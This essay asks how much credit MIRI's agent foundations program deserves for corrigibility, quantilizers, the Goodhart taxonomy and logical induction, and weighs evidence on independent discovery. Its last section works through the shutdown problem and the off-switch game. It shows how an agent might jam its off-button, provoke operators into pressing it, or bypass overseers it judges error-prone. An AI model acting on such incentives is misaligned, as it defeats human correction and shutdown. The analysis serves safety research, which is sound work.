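# How much credit agent foundations deserves for ideas that academics also had

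## The research program, the four ideas and the question of credit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organization in Berkeley, California, concerned with the dangers of AI systems more capable than people. From roughly 2013 to 2018, its researchers and their collaborators worked mainly on the mathematics of idealized agents, a line of research called agent foundations ("the program"). Four ideas from the program have close counterparts in academic work: corrigibility, quantilizers, the Goodhart taxonomy and logical induction. How much credit the program deserves for them depends partly on what academics had already done and what they would have done later if MIRI had never existed.

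### MIRI and agent foundations

According to MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organization in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and its purpose was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had come to think that giving such a system human values would be a problem in its own right, and the institute turned most of its research to that problem. Until 2012, much of its visible activity consisted of an annual conference and Yudkowsky's posts on reasoning, decision theory and AI, which led to the community blog LessWrong. Its mathematical period began in 2013, the year it was renamed MIRI.

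Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, both at MIRI, set out the program in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda with three main parts. The longest, on highly reliable agent designs, covers realistic models of the world, decision theory, logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted) and "Vingean reflection", which is reasoning about agents smarter than oneself. The other two cover agents that tolerate errors in their design and how to specify values. Logical induction is part of the work on logical uncertainty. Corrigibility and quantilizers are attempts at error tolerance, and the Goodhart taxonomy bears most directly on specifying values.

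MIRI also ran workshops and paid for groups elsewhere to hold their own, under the name MIRIx, so the program was never sharply separate from academia. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), for instance, grew out of a MIRIx workshop and extends a model by academics at Berkeley.

In 2017 MIRI added a more engineering-heavy line of research. In 2018, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a third-party chronology, it stopped publishing much of its work by default, so the program's public record is thinner from then on. One late product, *Embedded Agency* (2019), restates the program's problems and adopts the Goodhart taxonomy.

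MIRI now describes alignment research as a fairly small part of its activities, and tries to persuade policymakers to halt the development of increasingly general AI. Its leaders became pessimistic about the existing research directions in 2020 and announced a change of strategy in 2024. On its *Research* page, MIRI says that alignment research, both its own and the wider field's, had gone too slowly and was "extremely unlikely to succeed in time". That judgment doesn't settle whether anyone else would have had the same ideas.

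### Agents, utilities, policies and proxies

An agent, in this literature, is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Since an agent seldom knows for certain what an action will lead to, the standard theory scores the action by its expected utility: the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is. For an action *a* with possible outcomes *o*,

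$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} p(o \mid a)\, U(o).$$

An expected utility maximizer takes the action with the highest score. Suppose a trading program can make either a trade that earns 100 dollars for certain or one that earns 300 dollars half the time and otherwise nothing. If its utility function counts only the dollars it earns, the trades score 100 and 150, and the program chooses the riskier one. If that trade might also crash the market, the scores stay the same and the program still chooses it. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement of the quantilizer paper, uses a similar trader to show how a maximizer can do damage that its operators never thought to rule out.

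Dollars earned are a proxy here, a measurable score that stands in for what people really want. Proxies are common outside AI too. In an example from the EA Forum, a discussion site, if a university promotes researchers by the number of papers they publish, some will split one paper into three.

A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in every situation it might face, or the probability that it does each thing. Humans have policies in this sense too. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) represents a human overseer's policy as a function whose input is the value to her of a robot's proposed action and whose output is the probability that she lets the robot go ahead.

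### The four ideas and their near-relatives

Each of the four ideas starts from a difficulty with the expected utility maximizer. Each also has a near-relative, meaning work from outside the program that shares the idea's problem, method or result.

**Corrigibility.** A maximizer can usually get more utility by staying switched on, so it has a reason to resist shutdown. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, and looked for a utility function that would make an agent behave that way. A closely related idea is the off-switch game, in which a robot that is unsure what a human wants decides whether to let her switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that this uncertainty gives the robot a reason to let her, provided that she chooses well enough.

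**Quantilizers.** Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction *q* of some trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a human would be likely to take, rather than choosing the single top-scoring action. Control theorists had a related device, KL regularization, which penalizes an agent for departing from a reference way of behaving. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, the penalty applies to any departure from the system's uncontrolled behavior.

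**The Goodhart taxonomy.** Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Scott Garrabrant, another MIRI researcher, identified four ways this happens, which he called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The taxonomy is closely related to the list of specification gaming cases, in which a system meets its objective as written but defeats the purpose. Soares and colleagues cite an early case from 2002, when Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator. One of the evolved circuits used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) also mentions the taxonomy and such lists side by side in its review of work on Goodhart's law.

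**Logical induction.** Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of his beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) drops this assumption and gives a method of assigning probabilities to logical statements so that no efficient strategy for betting at those probabilities can make unlimited profits. Closely related work came from the logician Haim Gaifman, who in 1964 developed the notion of coherence that the paper uses. Probabilities are coherent in this sense if theorems get probability 1, contradictions get 0, and a statement never gets a higher probability than something it implies.

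What each idea shares with its academic counterpart varies. Corrigibility and the off-switch game address the same problem in different ways. Quantilizers use a method broadly similar to Todorov's, which also kept behavior close to a reference distribution, but he did this to make a class of control problems easier to solve and was not considering dangerous utility functions.

### Who came first

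The program often posted its ideas on its own website or a forum before presenting them at a workshop, so the date on a paper can be misleading. Soares and colleagues presented *Corrigibility* at an AAAI workshop in January 2015, but MIRI's *New paper* (2014) shows that the text was public on 18 October 2014. LessWrong's *Quantilization* entry lists a post by Taylor about quantilizers from 28 September 2015, two months before MIRI announced the paper. Garrabrant posted his taxonomy on 30 December 2017, and MIRI's *New paper* (2018) announced the fuller version that David Manheim helped write on 27 March 2018.

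It is hard to choose a starting point for the academic work. *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control* (2022) traces KL control to Kappen and to Todorov, whose paper dates from 2006. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) points to an older design, Kárný's from 1996, in which the engineer prescribes an ideal distribution of trajectories and looks for policies to match it. The clearest landmark for specification gaming is *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from people who work with evolutionary algorithms. Its contributors knew of no earlier collection of the kind, though individual cases had circulated for years.

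| Idea from the program | First public | Near-relative | First public | What the two share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | October 2014 (workshop paper, January 2015) | Off-switch game | November 2016 | The problem of an agent's incentive to resist shutdown |
| Quantilizers | September 2015 (paper, November 2015) | KL-regularized control | 2006 (a related design, 1996) | The method of staying close to a reference distribution |
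| Goodhart taxonomy | December 2017 (paper, March 2018) | Lists of specification gaming | March 2018 (single cases much earlier) | The subject: objectives that fail under optimization |
| Logical induction | September 2016 | Gaifman's coherent probabilities | 1964 | Part of the method: the notion of coherence |

The program arrived at corrigibility about two years before academics did. It reached the idea behind quantilizers roughly nine years after Todorov, and the idea behind logical induction roughly 52 years after Gaifman. The program and academics worked on Goodhart's law at nearly the same time. Asking whether an idea would have arisen without the program therefore means something different in each case.

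For corrigibility, the question is whether the Berkeley group or somebody else would have taken up the shutdown problem without the program's paper, and how much later. The off-switch game doesn't prove that they would have, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite the earlier paper and call their own model "similar in spirit" to its shutdown problem, so the game may owe something to it. Stuart Armstrong, one of *Corrigibility*'s four authors, was at Oxford and had written a technical report there in 2010 on utility indifference, which means making an agent indifferent to whether someone presses its button. Whether that report counts as the program's work or academia's depends partly on which of MIRI's collaborators one includes in the program.

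Quantilizers and logical induction raise no such question about influence on the related academic work, because Todorov's work (2006) and Gaifman's (1964) came first. Part of each idea already existed, and the open question is whether, and when, a control theorist or a logician would have developed the rest. For quantilizers, the rest is the use of a reference distribution to protect against a bad utility function, along with a guarantee. Taylor proved that an agent choosing from the top tenth of the trusted distribution has an expected cost at most ten times that of simply drawing from the distribution. For logical induction, the rest is the betting criterion and the algorithm that satisfies it.

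The dates help least in deciding credit for the Goodhart taxonomy. The post and the collection of anecdotes appeared two or three months apart, and Goodhart made his own observation in 1975. The decision to sort the failures by mechanism still needs explaining, since the evolutionary researchers were content to collect them.

### Three meanings of "credit"

MIRI describes itself as the first organization to work on the alignment of superintelligent AI as a technical problem, and says that it played a central role in building the field. The first claim is about priority and the second is about making a difference, and a group can easily have one without the other. If two groups are working on the same theorem and one posts a proof in March and the other in April, the March group has priority, but without it the proof would have appeared only a month later.

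Counterfactual credit is credit for the difference someone made compared with what would have happened without them. A natural way to measure it is by how much later the idea would have appeared if its originators had not produced it. The delay might be a few weeks or several decades, and some ideas might never have appeared. The replacement idea might also have been worse or better than the original.

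Quality is another separate question, and it doesn't depend on what anyone else did. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen requirements for good reasoning under logical uncertainty, most of them from earlier writers, and proved that their algorithm meets twelve. They also called the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A reader can admire the theorem and still believe that some logician would have found it within a few years.

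*Corrigibility* is nearly the opposite case. Soares and colleagues listed five requirements for a solution to the shutdown problem and reported that they had found no utility function that met them all. Yet their list has lasted. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports little progress on useful corrigible goals since they wrote it, and Nayebi (2026) restates the five requirements before building on them. This is good evidence that the paper was influential but weaker evidence that it made a difference, because without it later researchers might have cited another paper with a similar list.

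Arguments about the program go wrong when they switch between these meanings of credit. A critic who finds an older paper weakens the program's claim to priority. To weaken its claim to counterfactual credit, the critic would also have to show that the older paper's successors were on their way to the same idea. A defender who shows that the mathematics is good has established its quality, but has not yet shown that the idea would have come later without the program.

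For most practical purposes, what matters is the difference the program made. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, gave MIRI 500,000 dollars in 2016 and 3.75 million in 2017, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. A funder considering a similar grant today wants to know what it would achieve that would not happen otherwise. The question for each of the four ideas is therefore whether someone else would have produced it if nobody in the program had, how long that would have taken, and whether their version would have been as useful.

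## How to judge whether an idea would have arisen anyway

We can't observe what would have happened in the 2010s without MIRI, so any estimate has to rest on indirect evidence: what other people were working on, what they had read, and how often researchers in general arrive at the same result independently. This procedure has five steps, and their order matters because a mistake in describing the idea affects every later step.

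### Step 1: State the idea narrowly

An idea can include a problem, a name for the problem, a method and a theorem, and these parts may have different histories. Logical induction goes back at least to Gaifman if it means putting probabilities on logical statements, and only to 2016 if it means the betting criterion. Both descriptions are accurate, but they lead to different judgments about how much credit agent foundations deserves.

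The most common mistake is to describe an idea so broadly that everything matches the description. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. On that list, they credited the principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived some 1,800 years apart. They were stricter about the circulation of the blood, which they left out because Cesalpino's contribution in 1571 and Harvey's in 1616 seemed too different. A critic can also include so much detail (the notation, the exact bound, the worked example) that only the original paper could match, which would make every author seem irreplaceable.

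The safest approach is to describe each part of an idea separately before searching for similar work, so that the results don't influence the description. The name usually deserves the least counterfactual credit, because anyone who takes up a problem has to call it something, although a good name does help people find each other's work.

### Step 2: Find the nearest relative and compare it

Social scientists argued for decades over what counts as an "idea twin", according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. Two people may reach the same idea by different routes and put it in different words.

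One test is to compare what a reader could have done with each version of the idea. Todorov's readers, for example, would have learned nothing about guarding against a bad utility function. Another test is whether later authors keep citing two papers together for the same point, since they then evidently treat the papers as interchangeable. *How common is independent discovery?*, Matt Clancy's review of research on the subject, reports that a researcher named Bikard used this habit to identify 10,927 pairs of papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Many of the pairs had appeared back to back in the same journal issue, which is one way journals acknowledge a shared discovery.

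Looking for an idea in the academic literature usually goes wrong because people search by vocabulary. A search for "quantilizer" will not find the work of control theorists, who used other terms for staying near a reference distribution. Shared vocabulary can also mislead, since two papers may both cite Goodhart's law and have little else in common.

### Step 3: Check for contact

If the academic version of an idea came later, academics may have taken it from agent foundations, so their work is weak evidence about whether the idea would have arisen anyway. If the academic version came first, agent foundations researchers may have borrowed it. Citations, acknowledgments, shared authors and meetings that both groups attended can help show whether either group got the idea from the other.

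Citations can mislead in both directions. Someone who heard an idea at a workshop or read it on a forum may never cite it, which is a real concern with a program that posted so much of its work informally. Someone else may reach the idea alone, find the earlier paper while writing up, and cite it out of courtesy. A draft, talk or grant application from before the idea became public is much better evidence of independence than a gap in a bibliography. Even two people who never had any contact may owe the idea to a common source. Darwin and Wallace both read Malthus, as the philosopher of biology Telmo Pievani points out in *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?*

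The participants' own accounts need discounting. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton gave the rule of thumb that when a biography says a scientist cared little about priority, there is a fair chance of finding him in a priority dispute not many pages later. The surgeon William Halsted was "indifferent to matters of priority" according to his colleague Harvey Cushing. About twenty pages later, the book Merton cites includes a letter in which Halsted claims to have anticipated all of a rival's work on cocaine anesthesia by five or six years. People at MIRI have a similar reason to remember academics as far behind, and academics have a reason to remember having almost reached the same ideas themselves.

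### Step 4: Estimate the delay

How long an idea would have been delayed without its originator depends on who else had the tools and a reason to take up the problem, and on what they still lacked. MacIver (2018), in *Novelty Requires Explanation*, suggests asking why the people already working in an area had not thought of the idea. If it builds on something recent and they have not had time to think of it, the delay is probably short. Another possible reason is that hardly anyone works on the subject. MacIver guesses that he has put in between 1% and 5% of all the hours ever spent on test-case reduction, which means shrinking an input that makes a program fail. So it is not very surprising that he found new things there, but without him some of them might not have been found for a long time.

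Even when several people made the same discovery, historians usually don't know how many others worked on the problem and failed, as Merton observed. So nobody can say how many competent people must work on a problem before a solution within, say, ten years becomes likely.

Hindsight does the most damage at this step. Once an idea is familiar, earlier work seems to lead straight to it, and Pievani warns that looking back can make chance events seem inevitable. The best protection is to rely on documents written before the idea appeared, such as research agendas and lists of open problems. If academics had already listed the problem, some of them were probably working toward the idea. If none had, the path to it may be clear only in hindsight. In either case, the estimate of when academics would have reached the idea should be a range of years, often a wide one.

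### Step 5: Ask what people built on the idea in the meantime

A long delay in discovering an idea matters little if nobody would have used the idea in the meantime. Mendel presented his results on heredity in 1865, and three other botanists arrived at some of them in 1900. Biologists made so little use of his work in those 35 years that the science of 1900 might have looked much the same without him. Something similar happened with shatterproof glass. In the early 1900s, the chemist Édouard Bénédictus noticed that a flask coated with dried collodion had cracked without shattering. According to Pievani, he put his shatterproof glass in a cupboard and took it out again only when the car industry needed it.

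A short delay can matter a great deal if other results have to wait for the idea. Suppose a field needs result A before it can get B, and B before C. Someone who finds A a year early also brings forward B, C and everything that depends on them by a year.

Citation counts are a poor guide here, because many papers cite an idea only as related work and would have been the same without it. Work that needed the idea and had no ready substitute is better evidence. Whose version people used also matters. Merton notes that a discovery can go unnoticed until someone makes it again, and that a second discovery makes the field more likely to absorb it. The later discoverer may then have made more of a difference than the first.

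### How often people make the same discovery twice

For step 4, it would help to know how often discoveries have more than one discoverer. Ogburn and Thomas thought their list pointed to a general rule that many inventions become close to inevitable once a society has the materials for them. Merton (1961) took this further in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*. According to the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025), he found 261 cases and considered the idea of multiple discovery an example of itself, since people had been describing it anew since at least the early nineteenth century. He also proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), so the discoveries that need explaining are those with a single discoverer.

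Lists of discoveries that two people made independently show that this can happen, but not how often, because nobody compiled a matching list of ideas that occurred to only one person. Clancy gathered studies that can be used to calculate how often it happens.

| Field and period | What counted as the same discovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, 1966 | A scientist reports that someone has already anticipated his current project | 1.2% so far, so perhaps 2.5% over a whole project |
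| Structural biology, 1999–2017 | Separate teams work out closely related proteins at the same time | 2.9% |
| Evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Several papers introduce the same new technical word in one year | 5.6%, or perhaps 2–3% without authors who repeat themselves |
| US patents, 1998–2014 | The patent office rules on competing claims to one invention | 0.02% |

The protein figure is the most trustworthy. Structural biologists normally deposit a finished model in a shared database before they publish, and the deposit is usually confidential until then, so the database shows when two teams were working on the same protein. The 1966 figure comes from a survey of 1,947 academics, and raising it from 1.2% to 2.5% depends on the assumption that respondents were on average halfway through their projects. In the same survey, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once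 in their careers, which is compatible with a low rate per project because a career contains many projects.

The patent figure comes from a US rule, in force until 2013, that gave a patent to whoever invented first rather than whoever filed first. The patent office therefore had to settle competing claims. It issued 1,329 such decisions, while inventors filed about 6.3 million successful applications over a comparable period.

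All of these rates concern discoveries made at nearly the same time. For later reinvention, Clancy estimates that at most 8% of patented inventions are invented again within a decade. He starts from a sample of 1.4 million US patents, about 14% of which were later used to reject someone else's application as not new. Many of those rejections were partial, so the applicant could still get a patent by narrowing the claim. In a separate set of applications, 56% were rejected on these grounds and 32% never became patents. If all those failures were due to lack of novelty, 57% of the rejections (32/56) would have been fatal. Applying that share to the 14% gives 8%.

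Clancy rightly puts little weight on the result, because it includes some people who copied an invention and tried to patent it, and leaves out everyone who found the invention already in the records and gave up.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, come much closer to Merton's view, concluding that breakthroughs typically emerge as multiple discoveries. They searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that independently displaced the same older reference. Their measure, the disruption index, is high when later authors cite a new paper but no longer cite the work it built on. However, *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) shows that one missing citation can move the index from one end of its scale to the other, and that the index can completely hide a simultaneous discovery if one of the papers cites the other.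 As in step 1, two papers can also make the same older paper obsolete without containing the same idea. Still, Li and colleagues studied breakthroughs, while Clancy studied mostly ordinary papers and patents, so both may be roughly right.

### Why the average wait misleads

It is tempting to turn a rate into a waiting time. Suppose that the chance of reinvention is constant, at λ per year. The chance that nobody has reinvented something after *t* years is then $e^{-\lambda t}$. If 8% of inventions return within ten years, 92% do not, so

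$$e^{-10\lambda} = 0.92, \qquad \lambda \approx 0.0083, \qquad \text{mean wait} = \frac{1}{\lambda} \approx 120 \text{ years}.$$

Without their original inventors, half of all inventions would still not have been made about 83 years later. Taken at face value, this estimate would mean that agent foundations deserves enormous credit for almost any idea it produced first.

But the calculation assumes that every invention is equally likely to be reinvented. Suppose that 92 of every hundred inventions interest only their inventors, while so many people are pursuing the other eight that someone reinvents each one within a year or two. The records would still show 8% a decade, but the 120-year average would be wrong for every invention.

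Evidence from structural biology suggests that real research is uneven in this way. Proteins that scientists could expect to be important attract far more teams, and the busiest cluster of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. If a second discovery took 120 years in the median cluster, and the chance of one rose in proportion to submissions, it would take about two and a half years in the busiest. Papers on proteins with more than one discoverer also received more citations over five years, 26 compared with 17.

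Clancy makes the same point with his rates for papers. If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is between 54% and 67%. At 10% a year, his guess for an important idea, it falls to 12%. He concludes that the core of science is fairly safe against the loss of any one person, and that the ideas most at risk are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. The useful number for the program's ideas is therefore how many people could see at the time that the problem mattered. Few could see this about the shutdown problem in 2014, but by the time of the Goodhart taxonomy, many more people were worrying about objectives that fail.

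### Why single discoveries are hard to verify

Once a discovery is public, the people most capable of making it independently tend to read about it and turn to something else. If only one person is credited with a discovery, several others may have been close to making it, or none, and the published record looks the same in both cases. When the US patent office began to disclose applications after 18 months rather than when it granted the patent, the number of later applications that infringed on pending ones fell by 5–15%, which suggests that some inventors had been reinventing things because they hadn't heard of them.

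Merton believed that most discoveries made by one scientist would also have been made by others if publication hadn't cut their work short. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, one of Merton's arguments was that scientists would not care so much about priority if they had no rivals. This concern shows that scientists believe they have rivals, but not how often those rivals are about to publish. The 1966 survey suggests that this is not very common on any one project.

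The best evidence comes from cases where methods or findings did not spread. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek kept his methods of making lenses secret, and other microscope makers took decades to catch up with him. The First World War separated Allied scientists from those of the Central Powers, and citations to the other side's work fell by 85%. The titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike each year of the war, though the papers should have stayed similar if most discoveries were inevitable.

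During the Cold War, some mathematical results stayed on one side for decades. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer before he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. But Clancy also notes that it is far from clear that the quality of American work changed much after the Soviet Union collapsed and its mathematics became widely available. The most important ideas may have already crossed over, or each side may have found them independently.

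A result that was lost and later recovered gives a similar test. If a proof turned up among a dead mathematician's papers after forty years and specialists still considered it a major advance, that would show they had failed to find it in all that time. Such cases are rare, so people usually ask the discoverer's peers how close they were. If everyone in a small field says "nowhere near", that is some evidence that the idea would not have arisen soon anyway. But peers may understate how close they were out of graciousness, and they cannot know what one of their own students might have found a year later.

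People who agree on the facts may still disagree about the counterfactual. Lorentz and Poincaré had much of the mathematics of special relativity before Einstein's 1905 paper. Some people take this as proof that the theory was about to be found anyway, especially as experiments had already counted against the alternatives. Others conclude the opposite, because the equations were available and nobody had seen what they meant. The disagreement is about step 1, and whether "special relativity" names a set of equations or an interpretation of them. General relativity is hard to judge because the competing work wasn't independent. David Hilbert came close to beating Einstein to the final equations in 1915, but he was working from Einstein's earlier proposals, so we can infer little about when anyone would have started without them.

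### Whether discoveries are inevitable

Philosophers and historians have a more general version of this dispute, over whether science had to arrive at the results it did. Those who think so mainly cite multiple discoveries. They argue that if two people with different minds find the same thing, neither mind can explain the discovery. Brooke suggests that some philosophers like these cases because they seem to support a simple picture of science, in which enough accumulated data makes the next step irresistible. The steamboat fits this picture well, since anyone who had a boat and a steam engine might think of combining them, but the wheel is a poor fit if, as Ogburn believed, people very probably invented it only once.

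Pievani accepts that some discoveries come from a race toward a known goal. He compares them to convergent evolution, in which bats and some birds separately developed echolocation because both had to find their way in the dark. But he denies that all discoveries are "in the air". Even Darwin and Wallace depended on voyages that might not have happened. He also thinks the discoveries with the greatest impact are more likely to be accidental, because established scientists tend to stay near what they already know. This part of his case is weaker, and he offers it as a clue, not as proof.

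Merton's position was less extreme than his slogan. He held that a discovery is inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had yet identified well, and that having fewer people work on a problem could make its solution "anything but inevitable", at least for a time. He also thought that a great scientist does the work of a considerable number of lesser ones, who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them. The same could be true of a small research group. Each of its ideas might have been likely to occur to someone else, even if no other single group was likely to have produced them all.

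The general dispute over whether discoveries are inevitable matters less for dividing credit than it seems to. Someone who believes that every truth about agents will eventually be discovered can still think that the program led to one being discovered thirty years earlier, and an idea for controlling AI systems may be worth far more before those systems exist than after.

### Language models with a cutoff date

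Researchers can't rerun history, but they might one day use language models to test whether an idea would have arisen anyway. They would train a model only on text from before the discovery, give it the problem and see whether it finds the answer, repeating the trial thousands of times and counting the successes. They could also remove a single paper from the training text and train again, to learn how much the result depended on it. The cutoff for corrigibility would have to fall before October 2014, when MIRI made its paper on the idea public.

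The first difficulty is keeping later information out of the training data. Web pages often carry an early date but include later edits, and a scanned book may come with a modern introduction. A model that is good at picking up faint patterns could learn about later ideas from such hints. An experimenter who fills gaps in the record with text from a current model adds another leak, because that model was trained on later writing.

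A clean experiment would show that someone who had read the available work and was looking for the answer could have found it, but not that anyone would have looked, which depends on jobs, funding and fashion. The experimenter also has to state the problem in the prompt. For an idea like corrigibility, where the program's researchers published a problem they could not solve, stating the problem was most of the contribution, so the prompt would give the model what the experiment was supposed to test.

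## Corrigibility and the off-switch game

The idea of controlling a thinking machine by switching it off goes back at least to Alan Turing. In a 1951 radio talk that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote, he mentioned "turning off the power at strategic moments" as a way to keep such machines subservient. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that an agent with almost any goal would have a reason to resist being switched off, even without a survival instinct. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell later gave the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it is dead.

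The general danger had therefore been described in print six years before MIRI released *Corrigibility* in October 2014. *Corrigibility* asked the more precise question of whether any utility function makes an agent let people switch it off without also making it want to be switched off.

### The shutdown problem

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it does at least four things. It tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps with them. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It repairs safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the damage. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

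Soares and colleagues did not think penalties for bad behavior were a promising way to make an agent corrigible. If an agent benefits when its programmers hold false beliefs, a penalty for deception gives it a reason to look for ways to mislead them that fall outside their definition of deception. Soares and colleagues compare using such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

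They then narrowed the question to a shutdown button. They didn't expect anyone to fit a real AI system with their design, but shutdown is a crude form of correction and simple enough to write down. In their model, the agent takes an action, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then takes a second action, which may be to shut down. The programmers have a utility function $U_N$ for normal operation, which is a first attempt at stating their goals and may be wrong. They also have a function $U_S$ that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into one utility function that meets five requirements:

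1. The agent has an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents, including its own successors, only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious approach is to use $U_S$ if someone presses the button and $U_N$ otherwise. Suppose the agent expects 10 units of utility from normal operation and 0 from shutting down, and there is a 30% chance that the programmers will press the button. Leaving the button alone is worth 7. If jamming the button would lose the agent only 1 unit, jamming is worth 9, so the agent jams it. If the reward for shutdown is raised to 50, the agent does best by getting someone to press the button, and it might deliberately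 behave badly to alarm them into doing so. Shutdown must also be worth 10 for the agent to have no reason to interfere in either direction.

### Utility indifference

It is hard to keep the two values equal, because the agent's prospects change as it goes along. If it wins the lottery, normal operation suddenly becomes worth much more than shutting down. Armstrong's technique of utility indifference, which he had described in his 2010 report, deals with this by adjusting the reward for shutdown to match. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyzed, the agent gets a correction term on top of $U_S$, which depends on its first action $a_1$:

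$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1].$$

The correction is the utility the agent would have expected from normal operation minus the utility it expects from shutting down. If normal operation is worth 100 and shutdown is worth 10, the correction is 90, so the agent expects 100 either way. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't sacrifice any of the utility it expects from normal operation to make a press more or less likely.

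However, the method fails the requirement about successors. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machines, and making them stop safely when someone presses the button would take a little extra work. Leaving this feature out might make a shutdown disastrous, worth −1,000 instead of 10. But the correction would then rise from 90 to 1,100 and cancel the loss, so the agent would skip the work, however little it saved and however large the disaster.

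The method also gives the agent a strange incentive to "manage the news". Since the agent expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button, it plans as if nobody will. Suppose it gets 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The expected utility without a press is then 10, and the correction makes a press worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. An agent that could not reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive after any bad luck, so that its programmers would press the button.

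According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version avoids the problem with successors but still makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and take bad gambles.

They thought the agent might avoid the coin problem if it considered what pressing the button would cause instead of what it would indicate. The problem with successors looked harder, because it came from the compensation that the whole method depends on. It was also unclear how much normal utility an agent should give up to keep its machines under control. An agent willing to give up any amount might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

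Even the meaning of "shut down" was uncertain, because an agent putting up a building might endanger people by stopping all its machines at once. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was still open and that solving it might require giving up utility maximization altogether.

### The off-switch game

The Berkeley researchers changed what the agent knows. In their game, a robot is considering an action that affects a human. She knows what the action is worth to her, but the robot has only an estimate. The robot tries to get as much utility for her as it can, and it moves first, with three options:

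- **Act.** The robot carries out the action at once, bypassing the human.
- **Switch off.** The robot turns itself off, which is worth 0.
- **Defer.** The robot tells the human what it would like to do and waits. She either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

The robot gets to choose whether the human can use the switch, which may seem odd. Filan (2021) asked Hadfield-Menell about this on the AI safety podcast AXRP. Hadfield-Menell explained that the model was meant to measure a robot's incentive to keep human oversight, so it had to give the robot a way to avoid that oversight.

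Suppose that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

$$0.6(10) + 0.4(-10) = 2,$$

and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a perfectly rational human, she allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so deferring is worth

$$0.6(10) + 0.4(0) = 6.$$

Deferring gains 4 compared with acting, the expected loss that the human prevents (0.4 × 10). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and does strictly better if it believes the action could turn out either good or bad. They point out that this is closely analogous to the standard result in decision theory that free information never lowers a rational agent's expected utility.

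Now suppose that the human makes the wrong choice with probability *p*. She allows a good action with probability 1 − *p* and a bad one with probability *p*, so deferring is worth

$$0.6(1-p)(10) + 0.4p(-10) = 6 - 10p.$$

In this example, the robot is wrong 40% of the time when it acts on its own judgment, so deferring to a person beats acting only while *p*, the person's chance of being wrong, is below 0.4. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, it would bypass anyone who made mistakes more than 5% of the time.

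The human in the paper is a little more realistic, because she makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative is then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\dot{\pi}^H] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

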